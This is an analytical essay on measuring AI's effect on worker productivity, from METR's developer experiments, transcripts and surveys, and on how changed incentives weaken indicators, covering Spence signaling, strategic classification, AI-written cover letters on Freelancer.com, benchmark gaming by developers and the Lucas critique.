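If the researchers had a list of all 100 tasks, they could recover the 30% from the first study by reweighting, as the benefits office could for its new mix of claimants. This works only if the withheld tasks resemble the submitted ones of the same kind, and they may not. One developer told METR about avoiding tasks that would take 20 hours without AI but only 2 with it, a time saving of 90%.

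TFD roughly adjusted the results of the actual experiment. It assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest savings in the data. This raised the overall estimate from 6% to 20%. TFD chose assumptions that favour a large effect and warns that no such calculation can correct for missing data, but the result still shows how much the estimate depends on the missing half.

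### Better tools, more skilled users or a different sample

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the change from +19% to −18%. If both intervals are 95% intervals and the two estimates are independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. That figure is only a rough guide because the same ten people contribute to both estimates, so they are not quite independent. Three main explanations remain, and all may be partly true.

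The obvious difference between the two experiments is that the tools had improved. Developers in the first mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with AI features. By the second, many open-source developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can do much longer tasks on their own.

The developers may also have become better at using AI. Only 44% of those in the first experiment had used Cursor before. But AI slowed that group about as much as it slowed the others, and Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. This is evidence against a quick gain from practice with Cursor, but it is little evidence about what people learn from months of working with agents.

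The sample also changed. Six of the original 16 developers did not return, but the 19% figure includes them, so a fairer comparison would recalculate the first estimate for the ten who did. The new developers came from more varied projects, including smaller and less mature ones. Becker and colleagues had found signs that large, mature codebases and developers' familiarity with them contributed to the slowdown, so one would expect AI to help the new group more. Yet the estimated speedup for that group is only 4%. Selection could explain this, but so could chance, because the intervals for the two groups overlap almost entirely.

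Researchers can separate the effect of the tools from other effects by giving different tools to similar people at the same time. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. They had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speedup of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, which removes the main reason to refuse to take part. However, the pilot used a single task and compared only the two models, so it can't be used to estimate the gain over working without either.

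### Which tasks to count

Even if everyone took part and submitted every task, there would be more than one correct answer, because people choose different tasks once they have AI. In a note on task substitution, METR (2026) distinguishes the time saved on old tasks (those people would do without AI), the time saved on new tasks (those they choose when they have it), and the increase in the value of their work. Under simplifying assumptions,

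$$\text{gain on old tasks} \le \text{gain in value} \le \text{gain on new tasks}.$$

METR's example is an engineer who spends eight hours writing four documents and four pieces of code, at an hour each. AI halves the time for code, and the engineer now writes four documents and eight pieces of code in the same eight hours. The old workload would take six hours with AI instead of eight, a gain of 33%. The new workload would take twelve hours without AI instead of eight, a gain of 50%. The gain in value is between these two figures and depends on how well extra code can substitute for documents.

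The gap between these measures widens as AI improves. If a piece of code used to take five hours and now takes one, the gain in METR's model is 67% measured on old tasks, 124% measured by value and 200% measured on new tasks. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick, and that adds much less value than you would expect from the time saved.

The inequalities assume that people know how much AI helps them and choose their tasks accordingly. The developers in the first experiment did not know, and METR accepts that such errors could reverse the inequalities. The mix of tasks in the experiments probably falls between the old and the new, since developers chose their tasks without knowing whether they would have AI. Forecasting how much more a company will produce requires the gain in value, which none of these time measurements gives directly.

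### Other experimental designs

METR's report on the second experiment lists several alternatives, including shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay. These changes should reduce refusals, but the pay needed will rise as people lose more by working without AI.

A study could also give everyone the same task. Developers then have no tasks to withhold, but they can still decline to take part, and the researchers have to choose a task that represents real work. Becker and colleagues criticise an earlier trial, which found a 56% speedup, for its choice of task. Participants wrote a very basic web server, which is unlike most software work and probably close to examples in the model's training data. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used more realistic material. Five people reproduced the computations in 20 research papers with and without agents, and they finished faster with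 agents. But all five were co-authors of the study and knew when they were using AI, so their hopes for the result could have affected how they worked.

Another option is to assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none. Developers would then have less reason to withhold particular tasks, but half of them would have to give up AI entirely, so more of its keenest users would refuse to take part. The estimate would also be less precise. In METR's design, each developer works under both conditions, which largely cancels out differences in skill between developers. If 57 developers were split into two groups instead, a few unusually fast ones in either group could noticeably change the result.

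### Transcripts, surveys and company records

Researchers can avoid the control condition by estimating how long people's work would have taken without AI. METR tried this with 5,305 transcripts of its own staff using Claude Code in January 2026. A language model estimated, from a summary of each session, how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful parts. METR measured the time people spent by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message. The ratio of estimated time to time spent, averaged for each of the seven staff members, ranged from about 1.5 to 13.

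METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the productivity gain. Transcripts have the opposite selection problem from the experiment, because they contain only the work people chose to do with AI. In the example of the 100 tasks, transcripts covering only the 40 tasks where AI helps most would show a saving of 60%, compared with 22.5% in the experiment and a true saving of 30%. Someone who is four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings is 2.5 times as productive overall only if all the extra work is worth doing, and often it isn't. Of eight pieces of one person's work that METR checked, about three and a half would not have existed without AI. The language model's estimates were also usually higher than the staff's and typically off by a factor of two or three, though METR could compare them on only 34 sessions.

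In the transcripts, the person with the highest ratio ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between about 1.1 and 1.5. This is a correlation among seven people, but it suggests that experiments in which people do one task at a time miss part of the benefit of using agents. The transcripts and the experiment don't give a proper range for the true effect, because they cover different people doing different work.

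Surveys are cheaper and can reach far more people. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. This fits METR's argument that time savings overstate gains in value. Respondents estimated that AI had let them produce 1.3 times as much value a year earlier, and they expected this to rise to 2.5 times by March 2027.

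There are good reasons to doubt the size of these figures. In the first experiment, developers' estimates were too favourable to AI by about 40 percentage points. METR staff, who knew this, reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey, although their work may also differ from that of other groups. METR examined seven people who reported gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could see the public results of the work in two cases, and was confident that both people had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the survey has a selection problem of its own. Respondents must also imagine working without AI, which will get harder as they forget what that was like.

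METR's later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used company records to compare Anthropic's recent progress with its earlier pace. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Because this method measures a whole organisation's output, no one can distort the result by withholding a task. But attributing the change to AI requires ruling out other causes. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, but outsiders can't fully check its reasoning because Anthropic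 redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Standards for reporting such trials

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets out 33 guidelines for experiments of this kind, including fixing the model version, checking whether people in the control group are secretly using AI, and requiring a p-value below 0.005 before making a novel claim about AI's impact. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect.) The interval for METR's original slowdown implies a p-value of about 0.03, and the p-value for the change between the two experiments is about 0.02, so neither would meet the threshold. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

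*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that such studies should describe how AI changes people's behaviour and that formal hypothesis tests make little sense for them. METR's experience supports both positions to some extent. Without random assignment in the first experiment, the developers' belief that AI had saved them time would have gone unchallenged. In the second experiment, METR learned about the withheld tasks by asking the developers, and a stricter significance threshold would not have revealed them.

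The guidelines also include a template that requires a claim to name the population, the tasks, the kind of AI access, the alternative, the period and the size of the effect. For the first experiment, the population is 16 experienced developers working on large projects they knew well. For the second, the claim must limit the population to developers who were willing to do half of their submitted tasks without AI in late 2025, and the tasks to those they were willing to submit. If METR repeated the experiment with the same recruitment rules and pay, that description would cover different people and tasks.

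## How changed incentives make an indicator lose its meaning

The developers who withheld tasks from METR were avoiding tedious work rather than trying to influence the result, but people do try to influence it when a job, a loan or a university place is at stake. An employer can't see in advance how well an applicant will work, so they rely on an indicator that has accompanied good work in the past. If a good indicator brings a larger reward, or takes less money or effort to produce, applicants change their behavior. The indicator can then become uninformative even though the employer still applies the same rule.

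### Costly signals

If every applicant wants to look good, it is not obvious why an employer should learn anything from the ones who do. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, gave what became the standard answer. He distinguishes indices, which are attributes applicants can't change, such as age, from signals, which they can change by spending money, time or effort, such as education. A signal separates good applicants from bad ones only if the good ones can acquire it with less money, time and effort overall.

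In his example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2, and the employer can't tell them apart. Reaching education level $y$ costs the less productive workers $y$ and the more productive ones $y/2$. Education doesn't make anyone more productive. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least $y^*$ of education and 1 to everyone else, so reaching the cut-off raises a worker's pay by 1. The less productive workers stay away if $y^* > 1$, and the more productive ones reach the cut-off if $y^*/2 < 1$. The cut-off therefore separates the two groups whenever

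$$1 < y^* < 2.$$

With $y^* = 1.5$, the less productive workers would have to spend 1.5 to gain 1, while the more productive workers spend only 0.75. Each new group of employees confirms the employer's belief that educated workers produce more.

Now suppose that a new technology lets anyone reach level $y$ for $0.1y$. Everyone spends 0.15 to gain 1, and the employer finds that educated workers are no better than average. Raising the cut-off doesn't help, because any level worth reaching for one group is worth reaching for the other. If the technology had instead halved both groups' costs, a cut-off between 2 and 4 would have separated them again. So a signal can still work after it becomes cheaper, provided that it still costs one group more than the other and the employer can require a higher level.

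An informative signal can leave the people who send it worse off. Without a signal, if the two groups are equally large, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. With the cut-off at 1.5, the more productive workers keep 1.25 after their education costs and the others get 1, so both groups are worse off.

### Goodhart's law and strategic classification

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is too strong if taken literally. In Spence's example, every worker knows the cut-off and may aim for it, yet the cut-off still separates them. Goodhart's law is a warning about a tendency, and a decision-maker can't use it to work out which indicators will fail, or by how much.

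Models of strategic classification can answer that question if we know how hard it is for people to change the indicator. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with the finding that children from homes with many books do well at school. If a school used the number of books to choose its pupils, parents could buy books that no one reads. The number of books was linked to success before any school rewarded it, whereas education in Spence's example is informative only because employers reward it.

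In the model, the decision-maker first publishes a rule $f$ that accepts people ($f=1$) or rejects them ($f=0$) on the basis of their features $x$. A person can then change $x$ to $x'$ at a cost $c(x,x')$. If acceptance is worth $\gamma$, the person makes the change when

$$c(x,x') < \gamma\,[f(x') - f(x)].$$

People the rule already accepts have nothing to gain by changing. Those it rejects find the change that would get them accepted with the least effort, and make it if that effort is less than $\gamma$.

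Suppose a firm has 100 applicants. Fifty are suitable, with ten each scoring 45, 55, 65, 75 and 85. The other 50 are unsuitable, with ten each scoring 15, 25, 35, 45 and 55. The firm accepts everyone who scores at least 60, and acceptance is worth $100 to an applicant. Applicants can raise their scores without becoming more suitable.

| Cost of one extra point | Who raises their score to 60 | Suitable accepted | Unsuitable accepted | Share of accepted who are suitable |
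|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | Nobody | 30 | 0 | 100% |
| $10 | Those on 55 | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| $5 | Those on 45 or 55 | 50 | 20 | 71% |
| $2 | Everyone below 60 | 50 | 50 | 50% |

At $2 a point, the firm does no better than if it chose at random. In each of the first three rows, it makes the right decision for 80 of the 100 applicants, because some suitable people with low scores also reach the cutoff. A firm that tracked only its overall accuracy would therefore not notice the decline until the cost fell below $5 a point.

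Unlike in Spence's example, all applicants here pay the same price per point, but suitable people start closer to the cut-off. In both cases, a cut-off separates two people when the reward is more than one person's total cost of reaching it and less than the other's.

The firm could not have found the 50% by testing its rule on old applications, because those applicants had not responded to the new price. The response changes both the mix of scores and what a given score means, so it is partly a conditional shift.

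The table simplifies how people respond. Podimata (2025) explains in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* that most of this research assumes that people know the rule and choose the best response to it, and that the decision-maker knows how much money or effort changes require of them. In practice, people seldom know the whole rule. Some firms keep their rules secret to prevent manipulation, but Hardt and colleagues point out that rules leak and that outsiders can often infer them from the decisions. Researchers have also used the model to design classifiers that account for manipulation in advance.

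### Gaming and real improvement

A student who wants a university place can improve their class rank by moving to a weaker school or by studying harder, but only studying makes them better prepared. Podimata distinguishes features that cause the outcome, so that changing them also changes the outcome, from proxies, which can change without affecting it. For example, opening extra credit accounts may raise a borrower's credit score without making them more likely to repay.

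If the ten unsuitable applicants who scored 55 had become suitable by learning the job, the firm would have been right to accept them. Rising scores therefore don't prove that applicants are gaming the measure. To find out whether they are, the firm has to compare the new high scorers' later work with that of earlier applicants who had the same scores.

People choose between manipulating an indicator and improving what it measures according to how hard each is and how well it works. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models people who can do nothing, manipulate their features or improve, where improvement is the more reliable route to acceptance. When improvement is easy, people improve even in cases where manipulation would not be worth the effort. When improvement is very hard, everyone who acts manipulates. A technology can therefore lead people to game an indicator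 by making manipulation easier, even if improvement is no harder than before.

### Cover letters on Freelancer.com

Language models have done roughly this to written job applications. Two teams have studied the effect on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and workers apply with a price (a bid) and a short letter.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 small coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024. They had a language model score cover letters from 0 to 18, mainly for how closely each one responded to the particular job. Letters that workers had copied almost word for word from their other applications got no credit for tailoring. Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, a letter that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as a $26 lower bid. In applications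 from late March 2024 onwards, the equivalent was a $15 lower bid. Scores had also become more spread out, so the effect of each point had fallen further, by almost two thirds.

Employers had good reason to pay less attention to the letters. In the earlier period, each extra point made a hired worker 1.7 percentage points more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. In the later period the estimate was zero, with a 95% interval of about half a percentage point either side, which is too narrow for the smaller later sample to explain the change. These figures cover only hired workers, and Galdin and Silbert think this selection makes the earlier relation look weaker than it was.

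The time workers spent on an application, which the website records but employers can't see, predicted five-star work almost as well after language models became available as before. The letters had been useful because they reflected this time, but among letters written with the website's own AI tool, those that took longer were on average less tailored. The effort that had separated workers was small, since before ChatGPT they spent an average of a minute and a half reading the job post and writing the letter.

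The letters' scores were more spread out than before, but employers could no longer learn much about the workers from the differences. Someone who had trained a hiring model on applications from 2021 and 2022 could have tested it on held-out applications from the same years and found that tailoring predicted good work. The same model would later have favoured letters written with the AI tool, which scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for letters before ChatGPT.

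### How far the studies isolate the cause

A comparison of 2022 with 2024 reflects everything that changed in between. Applications per job more than doubled, job posts became longer, and language models may have changed how well people code as well as how they write. The timing does suggest that AI played a part, since the advantage of a tailored letter began to shrink soon after ChatGPT appeared and shrank further after the website launched its writing tool in April 2023. But Galdin and Silbert acknowledge that this evidence can't separate the loss of the signal from other effects of language models.

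Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market based on Spence's, in which more able workers find it easier to put effort into an application. They estimated it from data before ChatGPT, then simulated the same market without signals, where workers choose only their bids and employers judge ability from visible characteristics such as reputation. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Nobody has observed these changes on the website. The results depend on estimates of ability, which Galdin and Silbert inferred from workers' bids and effort. The simulation also removes the signal entirely, whereas real employers in 2024 still gave tailored letters some weight.

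Part of the simulated effect comes from prices. More able workers tend to have higher costs, so they are hired less often when applicants compete mainly on their bids. Average wages fell by 5%, but employers were about as well off as before, because lower wages offset the lower ability of the workers they hired. In a market where the most able workers had the lowest costs, losing the signal would do much less harm.

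Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, looked more closely at the launch of the writing tool. Their data cover 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs between January and September 2023, and they measured tailoring by the overlap in important words between letter and job post. Only workers on certain membership plans could use the tool, and employers could not see who had used it. This allowed a difference-in-differences comparison, in which the effect of access on tailoring is

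$$(\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{access}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{no access}}.$$

Changes that affect both groups equally cancel out in this comparison. Access to the tool raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations, and using it raised tailoring by 1.31. The main threat to the tailoring result is that OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the tool appeared. Cui and colleagues have to assume that any difference in how GPT-4 affected the two groups had settled by then. Their checks suggest that the result would hold under moderate violations of that assumption. Workers with access also received 5% more callbacks (private conversations that employers start with applicants) in this comparison, but that estimate did not hold up in the checks.

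The study's best-known figure, a 52% fall in the correlation between tailoring and callbacks, comes from a weaker design, which compares a regression coefficient across the whole market before and after the launch. Employers saw letters from both groups of workers, so there was no unaffected group to compare with, and GPT-4 or anything else that changed that spring could have contributed to the fall. But the fall began in the first month after the launch and was larger among employers who had hired on the website before (51%, against 29% for the rest), as one would expect if these employers noticed that letters had changed.

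The correlation also fell by 36% for letters written without the tool. Cui and colleagues take this as a sign that employers had started to discount tailored letters in general. If so, workers who still wrote their own letters lost part of the reward for doing it well. But some of the letters written without the tool may have been written with ChatGPT, and the data can't show how many.

Employers meanwhile gave more weight to work histories. The relation between callbacks and the website's reputation score, which is based on past reviews, became 22% stronger. A worker can't produce a record of past jobs with one click, but newcomers don't have one. The record may also be a poor replacement for letters, since in Galdin and Silbert's model, reputation and the other visible characteristics account for only about 3% of the variation in ability that letters had revealed.

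Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs that employers filled or that workers completed. This is compatible with the simulation, in which the overall hiring rate falls by only 1.5% and the main change is in who gets the work. But the study does not measure the ability of the people hired, so it does not directly support that change. Even before the tool, tailoring explained less than 0.03% of the variation in who got a callback, after controlling for the other characteristics in the regression.

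### Benchmarks as targets for developers

AI developers are in a similar position to the applicants. High benchmark scores attract customers and investors, so developers have a reason to raise them in whatever way is easiest. Here the system changes too, because developers train it with the score in mind. A developer can raise its model's score on a programming benchmark by making the model better at programming in general or by training it on leaked test questions. Evaluators often keep their questions private to prevent developers from training on them.

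Dave, Truong and colleagues tested this remedy in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), using a simulated market in which six developers, 51 groups of users, several kinds of funders, a regulator and the news media interact over 40 rounds. There are 13 benchmarks by the end. In the main runs, language models play the developers, funders and regulator, and decide each round how to spend money or whether to intervene.

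Every developer's model has a level $c$ in each of six abilities: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic work. A benchmark score is a weighted sum of these levels plus noise, and user satisfaction is a sum of the same levels with different weights. If $w$ are a benchmark's weights and $u$ those of the users whose needs most resemble what it tests, the gap between score and satisfaction, leaving out the noise, is

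$$g = w\cdot c - u\cdot c.$$

Developers can't see $w$, but they learn about it from their scores and invest accordingly. A private benchmark has somewhat different weights $w'$. The difference represents several things, including the credit that a public test gives for memorised questions. Switching to a private benchmark therefore changes the gap by $(w' - w)\cdot c$, plus any effect on what developers invest in.

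When all the benchmarks were private instead of public, the gap narrowed on 10 of the 13 and widened on three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The gap widened on those same three in all ten pairs of runs. In runs where simple rules replaced the language models, the gap narrowed on nine.

Making a clinical reasoning benchmark private can widen the gap between its scores and doctors' satisfaction. For example, a model with a level of 0.8 in reasoning and 0.5 in knowledge (invented figures) scores 0.59 on a public benchmark that gives knowledge 70% of the weight and reasoning 30%. If the private version weights them equally, the score rises to 0.65. The model is no more useful to a doctor, so if satisfaction was 0.55, the gap grows from 0.04 to 0.10. In the simulation, developers are stronger in reasoning because the benchmarks as a whole reward it more than knowledge.

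When Dave and colleagues ran private benchmarks that kept the public weights, the stable pattern disappeared, which confirms that the change in weights causes it. They then scored the developers' final abilities from the rule-based runs with both sets of weights, and this alone reproduced more than 90% of the change in the gaps. Going private therefore changed the gaps mostly by changing what the test measured, and hardly at all by changing what developers did in response. Developers' earlier choices still mattered, because the same calculation with their starting abilities gives the wrong direction of change for three benchmarks.

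Dave and colleagues' simulation shows that, under some assumptions, private tests can fail to bring scores closer to users' experience. It can't show how often this happens, because they chose the benchmark weights themselves and nobody has checked whether real private tests shift credit in this way. The results also depend on other choices. When they included a test of specialist knowledge among the opening benchmarks, the gaps for clinical and legal reasoning no longer widened in the rule-based runs. When they measured satisfaction only among users who care most about safety, the gap switched between narrowing and widening for four of the 13 benchmarks. Galdin and Silbert's simulation has a firmer basis because they estimated it from the behaviour of real workers and employers, but it also describes a market that nobody has observed.

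Dave and colleagues present their results as hypotheses and say that the simulation does not predict how any real market will behave. A direct test would compare scores with users' experience before and after a benchmark went private, while the other benchmarks stayed the same. They know of no case where that has happened.

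## The Lucas critique and relationships that break when rules change

The freelancers and job applicants in the previous section changed their behaviour because an indicator became easier to produce, while the employer's rule stayed the same. Authorities also change the rules themselves. A benefits office audits more claims, a court stops asking for cash bail, or a central bank responds more strongly to inflation. A statistical model fitted under the old rule can then fail, even if it has predicted accurately for years.

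### The argument

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the classic statement of the critique, the economist Robert Lucas objected to the way governments used large statistical models of the economy to compare policies. The equations in such a model describe, for example, how much households spend out of their income or how much firms invest. Lucas assumed that these equations summarise people's choices, and that people choose in light of what they expect, including what they expect the government to do. A new rule changes those expectations, which changes the choices and therefore the equations. In Lucas's words, "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models".

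Write $y_t$ for the state of the economy, $x_t$ for the policy, $\varepsilon_t$ for random shocks and $\theta$ for the numbers that analysts estimate from past data. The standard model was

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t),$$

and analysts compared policies by putting in different values of $x$ while keeping $\theta$ fixed. Lucas proposed treating a policy as a rule with its own parameters $\lambda$, for instance how far a central bank raises interest rates when inflation rises:

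$$x_t = G(y_t, \lambda, \eta_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta(\lambda), \varepsilon_t),$$

where $\eta_t$ stands for random departures from the rule. A change in $\lambda$ now affects the economy both through $x$ and through $\theta$, and the standard method leaves out the effect through $\theta$. An equation with $\theta$ fixed at its old value is a reduced-form relationship, which holds only under the old rule. To predict the effect of a new rule, one needs a structural relationship, which stays the same when the rule changes.

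Lucas's claim that any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models is too strong. A new rule won't change people's choices if they don't take it into account, and even a systematic effect can be too small to matter. How much a given relationship changes is therefore an empirical question.

### Audits and false claims

Suppose some claimants at the benefits office would file a false claim if it paid. Their possible gains are spread evenly between 0 and 1,000. The office audits a share $p$ of all claims at random, and a cheat who is unlucky enough to face an audit pays a penalty of 5,000. If claimants know $p$, they file when the gain exceeds the expected penalty of $5{,}000p$. The share of would-be cheats who file is therefore

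$$1 - \frac{5{,}000\,p}{1{,}000} = 1 - 5p$$

for audit rates up to 20%, and zero above that. With 5% of claims audited, 75% of would-be cheats file. With 15% audited, 25% do.

A model fitted to records from the years of 5% audits predicts 75% under the new rule too, because the result in those years was always 75%. A model of the choice predicts 25%. The old records cannot show which model is right, because both fit them perfectly. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (Vansteenberghe, 2026) credits Thomas Sargent with the sharpest statement of this problem, that two models can fit equally well under one rule and differ only in which of them still holds after the rule changes.

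To predict better, the office needs only the ratio of the penalty to the largest gain, which is 5, rather than everyone's gains. If it had audited 5% of claims in some years and 10% in others, it would have seen the share of would-be cheats who file fall from 75% to 50%. A straight line through those two points gives the correct share, 25%, at an audit rate of 15%. Vansteenberghe describes this as an example of Marschak's maxim, the general principle that the combination of parameters a policy question requires is often easier to estimate than each parameter separately. But the principle works best for policies close to those already tried. At an audit rate of 25%, the same line gives a share of minus 25%, which is impossible.

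The new audit rate also affects an AI system that screens claims. False claims become rarer, so a smaller share of its alarms will be correct, as with the fraud detector in the first section. The office could correct for this label shift if it knew the new number of false claims. However, only people with more than 750 to gain still cheat. If the system recognises their false claims better or worse than those of the people who stopped cheating, the share of false claims it catches will change too.

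### Lucas's own examples

One of Lucas's examples is the investment tax credit, which lets firms deduct part of the price of new equipment from their tax bill. Governments used it as a temporary measure to encourage investment in bad years, but Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated its effect by assuming that firms expected each credit to last forever. A firm that expects the credit to end soon has an additional reason to buy now, because new equipment will cost the full price once the credit ends, so equipment the firm already owns will be worth more.

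Let $q$ be the probability that a credit starts next year if there is none now, and $p$ the probability that an existing credit continues. With a cost of capital $r$ and a depreciation rate $\delta$, switching the credit on raises the capital that firms want by

$$\frac{1 + r + (q-p)(1-\delta)}{r+\delta}$$

times as much as under Hall and Jorgenson's assumption. For a credit that lasts one year and returns after an average of five years without it, Lucas set $p = 0$ and $q = 1/5$. With $r = 0.14$ and $\delta = 0.15$, the ratio is about 4.5. He assumed that firms adjust fully within a year and expected a more realistic delay to reduce the ratio somewhat. Even so, the standard method could have underestimated the effect several times over.

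Lucas's best-known example is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Many economists read it as a menu from which a government could choose permanently lower unemployment at the price of permanently higher inflation. In Lucas's model, sellers see the price of their own goods before they learn what has happened to prices in general. When all prices rise unexpectedly, each seller mistakes part of the rise for higher demand for their own goods and produces more. The gap between output and its trend is then

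$$a \times (\text{inflation} - \text{expected inflation}).$$

Suppose $a = 0.5$ and sellers expect 2% inflation. In past data, a year of 4% inflation goes with output 1% above trend. If the government decides to keep inflation at 4%, output will stay above trend only until sellers expect 4%. The policy can also change $a$. If it makes inflation more erratic, sellers learn to attribute more of any price rise to general inflation, and $a$ falls.

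### Good forecasts under the old rule

Lucas praised the models' short-term forecasts and wrote that his conclusion was only occasionally important for them. Forecasters re-estimated their equations often and adjusted them whenever recent predictions had been too high or too low, so they could keep up with slow changes in $\theta$ without knowing the causes. A good forecasting record is therefore no evidence that a model can compare policies. At the benefits office, a model updated every month would correctly predict 75% for as long as the audit rate stayed at 5%.

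Updating does not always help, even in the short term, because some policies change behaviour immediately. Lucas's example is an income tax surcharge that the government announces as temporary. People cut their spending by less than they would for a permanent tax, so the share of after-tax income they spend rises immediately.

Machine learning models can also predict well under one set of rules and fail under another. Pereira (2025), in *Predictive economics*, defends accurate prediction as a legitimate aim for economists even when the model explains nothing, but concedes that models which ignore structural relationships may fail when the regime changes and people adapt. This distinction seems reasonable. A predictive model is enough for deciding which claims to audit under the present rule, but using it to choose the audit rate requires some knowledge of how claimants will respond.

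### Changes that people miss or do not believe

If the office raises the audit rate to 15% without telling anyone, claimants still expect 5%, and 75% of would-be cheats still file. The old model stays accurate until claimants find out, and it is hard to predict when they will. Lucas concluded that no model, existing or improved, can forecast the effects of arbitrary, unannounced policies. He thought responses become predictable when the government announces a rule that people understand, but he did not claim that announced rules produce better results.

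Other economists have tried to use the period before people adapt. Eric Leeper and Tao Zha introduced the idea of a "modest" policy intervention, which is too small to change what people believe about the rule. If the share of claims that the office audits varies by chance between 4% and 6% from month to month, a month at 6% gives claimants no reason to suspect a new policy. Even if they noticed a permanent rise to 6%, filing would fall only from 75% to 70%, so the old model would be wrong by 5 points rather than 50.

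Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, explain why this argument covers only modest changes over short periods. Their method for finding the best path for interest rates assumes that each step surprises the public, but people who look ahead would eventually notice that the surprises all point the same way. For the United States in 2006 and 2007, the recommended path required large surprises for several quarters in a row, which Kitagawa and Martinalli acknowledge makes the assumption less credible.

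People may also hear of a new rule and doubt that it will last. If claimants think the office is equally likely to audit 15% or fall back to 5% because of the expense, they expect 10%, and half of the would-be cheats file. This is a problem for Lucas's own method, which treats a change of rule as unforeseen, even though people who form sensible expectations should also consider whether the rule will change. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, credits Thomas Cooley, Stephen LeRoy and Neil Raymon with showing that the strategy of Lucas and Sargent is open to the Lucas critique for similar reasons. Grossman proposes modelling how governments choose their policies too, and separating the question of what a rule would do from that of which rule to expect.

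### When the deep parameters move

A model of choice is only as stable as the things it treats as fixed, which economists call its deep parameters. These are usually people's preferences and the available technology. In the audit example, they include the spread of possible gains. If better forgery tools raise the largest possible gain to 2,000, then 62.5% of would-be cheats file at an audit rate of 15%. The choice model predicts 25%, which is far too low, although its account of how people decide is correct. Lucas noted that technological change shifts some parameters regardless of policy.

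The new rule could even change such a parameter directly. If frequent audits made claimants feel that the office distrusted them, some honest people might become willing to cheat. A model with a fixed number of would-be cheats would not account for this increase.

### Super exogeneity and how to test it

Economists needed a way to check whether a particular relationship had survived a change of policy. Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard supplied the concept in *Exogeneity* (1983). Suppose an analyst predicts an outcome $y$ from a policy variable $z$. Let $\phi_1$ be the parameters of that relationship and $\phi_2$ the parameters of the process that generates $z$, such as its average. The variable $z$ is super exogenous if the analyst can estimate the parameters of interest from the relationship alone, without also modelling $z$, and if changes in $\phi_2$ leave $\phi_1$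 unchanged. Hendry and Santos (2010), in *An Automatic Test of Super Exogeneity*, write the second requirement as

$$\frac{\partial \phi_1}{\partial \phi_2'} = 0 \quad \text{for all } \phi_2 \in C,$$

where $C$ is a stated class of interventions. They add that no relationship can be invariant to every possible change, which is why the definition needs $C$. (Machine learning researchers use a similar idea under the name of invariance across environments.)

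The benefits office shows how super exogeneity can fail. Let $z$ be the share of claims it actually audits in a month, which varies by chance around the official rate $\mu$. Claimants know $\mu$ but not $z$, so the share of would-be cheats who file is $1 - 5\mu$. An analyst who regresses filing on $z$ will find a slope of zero in the years of 5% audits and might conclude that audits don't deter anyone. When the official rate rises to 15%, the slope remains zero but the intercept drops from 0.75 to 0.25. In Hendry and Santos's notation, the expected value of $y$ given $z$ is

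$$1 + (\beta - \gamma)\mu + \gamma z,$$

with $\beta = -5$ for the effect of the expected audit rate and $\gamma = 0$ for the slope on the actual one. Because $\beta$ and $\gamma$ differ, the official rate $\mu$ enters the relationship and shifts it. If claimants instead knew each month's actual share before filing, both coefficients would be $-5$, the term in $\mu$ would vanish, and a single line would fit both periods.

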